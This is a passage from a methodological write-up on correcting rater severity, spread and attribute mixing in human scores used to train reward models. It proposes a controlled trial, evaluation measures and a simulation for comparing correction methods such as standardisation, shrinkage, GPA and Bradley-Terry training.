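A developer who needs rotation can still use shrinkage for the other corrections. With 20 calibration responses, and offsets and noise like PRISM's, the formula would weight a rater's own shift by 0.81 and the average shift by 0.19. Andreella and Finos's prior has a similar effect on rotations.

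## Testing the corrections in a reward model trial

The choice of correction can determine which of two responses a reward model learns to prefer. In this invented example, three raters scored responses A and B. Each rater's standard deviation comes from a much larger set of responses.

| Rater | A | B | Standard deviation | A minus B, in points | A minus B, in standard deviations | Assumed GPA weight |
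|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 25 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 70 | 76 | 5 | −6 | −1.2 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 62 | 68 | 5 | −6 | −1.2 | 1.08 |

The raw averages are 74 for A and 64.7 for B, because rater 1's gap is larger than the other two combined. Centring would not change A's lead of 9.3 points, since every rater scored both responses. Standardisation turns the three gaps into 1.6, −1.2 and −1.2, which average −0.27, so B leads. GPA multiplies each standardised gap by the rater's weight before averaging, which widens B's lead to 0.44. Raters would get roughly these weights if raters 2 and 3 correlated at about 0.8 with each other and 0.4 with rater 1. The scores imply that two of the three raters prefer B, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices gives B a two-thirds chance of winning, equivalent to a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69.

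The four gaps are in different units, so a gap of 0.69 does not mean a stronger preference than a gap of 0.44. The raw gap is in points, the next two are in standard deviations (weighted for GPA), and the last is in log-odds. It is fairer to compare the gaps after dividing each by the standard deviation of that method's labels over all responses. With the correlations above, A then leads by 0.93 on the raw scores, while B leads by 0.32 after standardisation and 0.53 after GPA. The corresponding Bradley-Terry figure would depend on the rest of the data.

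The winner depends on how far the developer shrinks the three standard deviations towards their average of 11.7. B leads only if each standard deviation keeps at least 77% of its original distance from that average.

None of these labels is correct by definition. The raw average is right to favour A if rater 1 noticed that B recommends a dangerous dose and the others merely preferred B's tone, but B should win if rater 1 just spreads scores more widely. GPA gives more weight to raters 2 and 3, which helps if rater 1 is careless but hurts if rater 1 is the only expert. Bradley-Terry training instead estimates how often people choose each response. Treating any of these labels as the truth would favour the method that produced it, so a fair trial needs judgements that none of the methods has used.

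### What researchers have already compared

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical reward models on several corrected versions of the same scores. Chen and colleagues came closest. They compared percentiles, standardised scores and raw averages, but trained a reward model only on the percentiles.

*TangoFlux* (2024), which introduces a text-to-audio system, reports human evaluations of competing systems as scores standardised separately for each annotator, as ranks, and as Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses. We could learn little about standardisation from agreement between these results, because standardising an annotator's scores never changes the order in which that annotator ranks the systems.

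Researchers have published many more results on regression and Bradley-Terry training. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 language models of up to about 10 billion parameters both ways, using HelpSteer2's ratings for regression and the preferences for the same responses for Bradley-Terry training. The table shows some of their RewardBench scores.

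| Language model | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Falcon3-10B | 85.9 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 |

Regression did better with 37 of the 40 models, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points. The gap averaged about 5 points for models under 3 billion parameters and 16 for those above 6 billion, so the results do not clearly support Ahrabian and colleagues' statement that it is much smaller for stronger models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the best versions of the two methods differed by only 0.3 points at 70 billion parameters.

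Regression's advantage may come partly from the set-up. Ahrabian and colleagues chose the weights for combining the five predicted attributes by testing them on held-out preference pairs, so the regression models also benefited from preference data. They also found Bradley-Terry training unstable and prone to overfitting. Neither method corrected for differences between raters.

The training method can affect a trial's results far more than a correction is likely to. A developer who compared GPA followed by regression against Bradley-Terry training on raw choices could easily credit GPA with a gain that regression produced.

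### Data and arms

The trial needs several raters per response, but the reward model should not be trained on all their scores at once. If every rater scored every response, severity would do little harm and centring would appear useless. The developer should instead keep one randomly chosen rater's scores for each training response. Repeating the trial with three and then five raters per response would show how quickly averaging makes the corrections unnecessary.

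The developer would probably have to collect new data. Here is one possible size for the dataset:

- Thirty raters score 40 calibration responses on four attributes and overall quality.
- Twenty of them, the fitting raters, score four responses to each of 800 prompts, with five raters per response.
- The other ten, the held-out raters, choose between responses to 200 further prompts. There are six pairs per prompt, and four people judge each pair.

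This adds up to 22,000 judgements, or about 730 hours at two minutes each. The four raters in Chen and colleagues' study spent about 900 hours scoring critiques, but each scored 113,898. They averaged about 7 seconds per critique if 900 hours is their combined total, or 28 seconds if each spent that long. Scores given that fast may be too noisy to show whether raters mix attributes.

The trial compares these labels:

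| Arm | Training label | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Average overall score | Baseline |
| Centring | The same, minus each rater's calibration average | Severity |
| Standardisation | Centred scores divided by each rater's calibration standard deviation | Spread |
| Shrinkage | Standardised scores, with each rater's mean and standard deviation pulled towards the panel's | Protection from noisy estimates |
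| Rater model | Quality estimated by a many-facet Rasch model | Uneven grades |
| GPA without rotation | Shifted and scaled attributes, combined into one reward | Weighting by agreement |
| GPA with rotation | The same, with rotation | Mixed attributes |
| Bradley-Terry | Choices implied by the raw scores | Discarding the size of the gaps |

The two GPA arms combine attributes by predicting the panel's overall score, and this step could help even without GPA. A further arm should therefore make the same prediction from standardised attributes. The most important comparison is between GPA with and without rotation, because simpler methods can do nearly everything else that GPA does.

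*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) is a useful template for the rater model. It gives each rater a severity but assumes that all raters share the same thresholds between grades, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate. The paper also checks the prediction errors, confirms that raters use all five grades, and calculates separation reliability, which shows whether the model can distinguish summaries despite measurement error. If the trial's rater model fails these checks, a poor result for this arm is only weak evidence against rater models in general.

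The Bradley-Terry arm may understate what direct comparisons could achieve, because its preferences are inferred from ratings. In early experiments for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, preferences inferred this way were "comparatively lackluster" for training, although the paper gives no figures. If the budget allows, the fitting raters should also compare some pairs of responses directly.

Every arm should start from the same language model and get the same number of training runs and the same learning rate search. For the arms that use regression, the developer should rescale the labels to the same mean and variance. Otherwise, the size of the training updates would depend on the labels' units. The reward models should train on the same responses, so if one method cannot use a rater's scores, the developer should remove those scores from every arm.

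### Splitting by prompt and by rater

A trial should keep all responses to a prompt together, in either the training set or the test set. A reward model that has trained on one answer to a question has learned something about that question, which makes the other answers easier to judge. Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem because their 113,898 critiques concerned only 950 source images. In each round of training, they used at most six edited versions of an image and three critiques of each version. A trial with such limits should also split its data by source image or prompt.

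Splitting the data by rater tests whether the reward model has learned preferences that other people share. Raj's uncorrected reward model ranked 64.0% of pairs correctly for raters absent from its training data, and 68.3% in a later test on nearly all the raters. The two tests used different sets of pairs, but part of the increase probably came from including raters whose preferences were in the training data.

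The final test uses new prompts and held-out raters. The developer estimates every correction from the fitting raters' calibration scores and sets it before looking at the test choices. The developer may use a held-out rater's calibration scores only to convert predicted rewards into points on that rater's scale when measuring score error.

Fitting corrections on the test scores can make a useless correction look good. Suppose all raters use the scale identically, but the developer fits an offset and a slope to each rater's ten test scores. The fitted lines absorb some of the random error, so the measured error falls by about 11%. On new scores, the same lines would raise the error by 10% or more. This false gain is larger than the 8.58% improvement that Raj found on held-out scores. With four attributes and ten responses, GPA fits 11 unknowns for each rater, which would reduce the measured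 error by about 15%.

Correcting the test scores with GPA would favour a reward model trained on GPA-corrected scores, so the held-out raters' choices should stay exactly as they gave them. The developer should also randomise which response appears first, because raters may favour one position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%, though the second responses may have been slightly better.

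### What each measure can detect

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score error, in the rater's own points | Wrong estimates of severity and spread | Whether the reward ranks responses better |
| Log-likelihood of choices | Reward gaps that are too large or too small | Nothing about order or size, but it is sensitive to units |
| Pair accuracy | Responses in the wrong order | The size of the gaps |
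| Agreement with held-out raters | Corrections that suit only the fitting raters | Harm to a minority, unless the developer reports groups separately |
| Quality of the trained language model | The practical effect of the correction | The cause of that effect |

Score error should be a secondary measure, because it mostly rewards knowing whether a person scores high or low.

The log-likelihood depends on the scale of the rewards, so it needs adjusting before arms are compared. Suppose people choose the better response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If an arm doubles every reward, its average penalty (the negative log-likelihood) rises from 0.58 to 0.67, although it ranks every response identically. Before comparing penalties, the developer should divide each arm's rewards by a single constant for that arm, chosen on separate validation choices.

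Pair accuracy doesn't need this adjustment. Raj's correction left pair accuracy unchanged, but a correction applied before training can change it by affecting what the reward model learns.

With 1,200 test pairs, the trial could detect only fairly large differences in accuracy. If two arms rank 10% of the pairs differently, the standard error of the difference is between 0.5 and 0.9 points, depending on how much the four people who judge each pair agree. A one-point improvement could therefore be due to chance. The developer should calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole raters and whole prompts. Raj resampled whole raters 4,000 times, which accounts for the correlation among each person's scores.

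The main outcome should be agreement with held-out raters. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched people's ratings less well on responses that divided raters, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. Besides the average, the developer should therefore report separate results for responses with high and low disagreement, and also for each cluster of raters.

Finally, the developer should train a language model with each reward model, because pair accuracy is a poor guide to how well the language model will perform. Raj cites a study of personalised feedback by Rezk and colleagues, which found a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 between the two. At those correlations, the more accurate of two reward models would produce the better language model only 54% to 66% of the time.

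The training algorithm has to be the same in every arm. HelpSteer2-Preference used one reward model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, and the resulting language models scored 58.6 with PPO and 85.0 with REINFORCE on Arena Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. The developer should also give the rewards the same spread in every arm and compare the language models at similar distances from their starting point.

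The held-out raters, or other people, should judge the final responses without knowing which arm produced them, because AI judges could distort the comparison. The best HelpSteer2-Preference reward model was within 2.2 points of a leading competitor on difficult test sets labelled by humans, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on sets labelled by GPT-4. The researchers suspected that the competitor had been trained on GPT-4's judgements.

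### A simulation with a known truth

Real raters never reveal whether they differ in scale use or in opinion. A simulation can, because the developer decides. A suitable model for rater *k*'s scores is

$$X_k = \mathbf{1}a_k^\top + b_k\,(C + D_k + E_k)\,M_k$$

Here *C* contains the responses' true attributes as most people see them, *D<sub>k</sub>* contains the rater's real disagreements, and *E<sub>k</sub>* is random error. The offsets *a<sub>k</sub>* represent severity, *b<sub>k</sub>* is the rater's spread, and *M<sub>k</sub>* mixes the attributes. The developer starts with random error alone, then introduces one difference at a time.

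The next table gives the expected share of pairs that the training labels put in the right order, before reward model training. It assumes that a different rater scored each response and that true helpfulness and random error have standard deviations of 20 and 10 points, respectively. The last column gives the result that would support GPA.

| Difference switched on | Setting | Uncorrected | Perfectly corrected | Result that would favour GPA |
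|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random error only | 85% | 85% | Rotation does almost no harm |
| Offset | Standard deviation of 11 points, as in PRISM | 80% | 85% | GPA matches centring |
| Spread | Half the raters use 0.5 times the normal spread and half use 1.5 times | 82% | 85% | GPA matches standardisation, and beats it when some raters are noisier |
| Attribute mixing | Half the raters rotate two attributes by 37 degrees, as Dev does | 80% | 85% | GPA with rotation clearly beats GPA without it |
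| Real dissent | A fifth of raters hold the opposite view | 71% | – | GPA preserves the minority's influence on the average reward |

GPA cannot do better than a good centring method in the offset condition, so even a perfect result there would not be a reason to choose GPA.

The condition with no differences between raters shows how much unnecessary rotation reduces accuracy. With four attributes, errors in the estimated rotations would reduce the share of correctly ordered pairs from 85.2% to about 83.0% with five calibration responses, and to about 84.7% with 20. By the same calculation, rotation improves accuracy on average only if raters' real rotations are larger than the errors in estimating them. With 20 calibration responses, the real rotations would have to exceed about 4.5 degrees for each pair of attributes.

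The mixing condition should also include mixtures that are not rotations, such as a strong halo effect or verbosity that affects only the helpfulness scores. GPA would be a safer choice if rotation did no harm in these cases.

The test of real dissent needs the most careful design, because the obvious version makes GPA look better than it is. If a fifth of raters reverse every judgement, the average reward still ranks responses as the majority does. GPA with reflections could reverse the minority's scores and raise the share of correctly ordered pairs from 71% to 85%. It would also exaggerate the reward gaps between responses, since the true average gap is only 60% of the majority's. Pair accuracy would not reveal this, but the log-likelihood could.

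A better version includes pairs that the minority cares about more. In the earlier population, three-quarters of people prefer response 1 by 1 unit and the rest prefer response 2 by 5, so the average favours response 2 by 0.5. If GPA reversed the minority's scores, the average would favour response 1 by 2. A majority vote also favours response 1, so the developer has to decide beforehand which answer counts as correct. GPA does well in this condition only if it recovers the chosen answer without losing agreement with the minority's own rewards.

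The developer should also simulate data from more than one model. Raj tested shrinkage on simulated panels of 100 to 1,394 raters and found that, with 1,394 raters, its average squared error was 0.2% above that of an ideal version given the true variances. However, the simulated raters followed the method's assumptions, which favoured shrinkage. A simulation in which every mixture is a rotation would similarly favour GPA.

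After testing the rater differences separately, the developer can combine them in one simulation, using a pilot study to choose realistic sizes. The combined simulation shows whether the full trial is worth running. If rotation improves the simulated reward model's accuracy by half a point and the trial can reliably detect only improvements of two points or more, the developer should collect more test pairs or leave rotation out.
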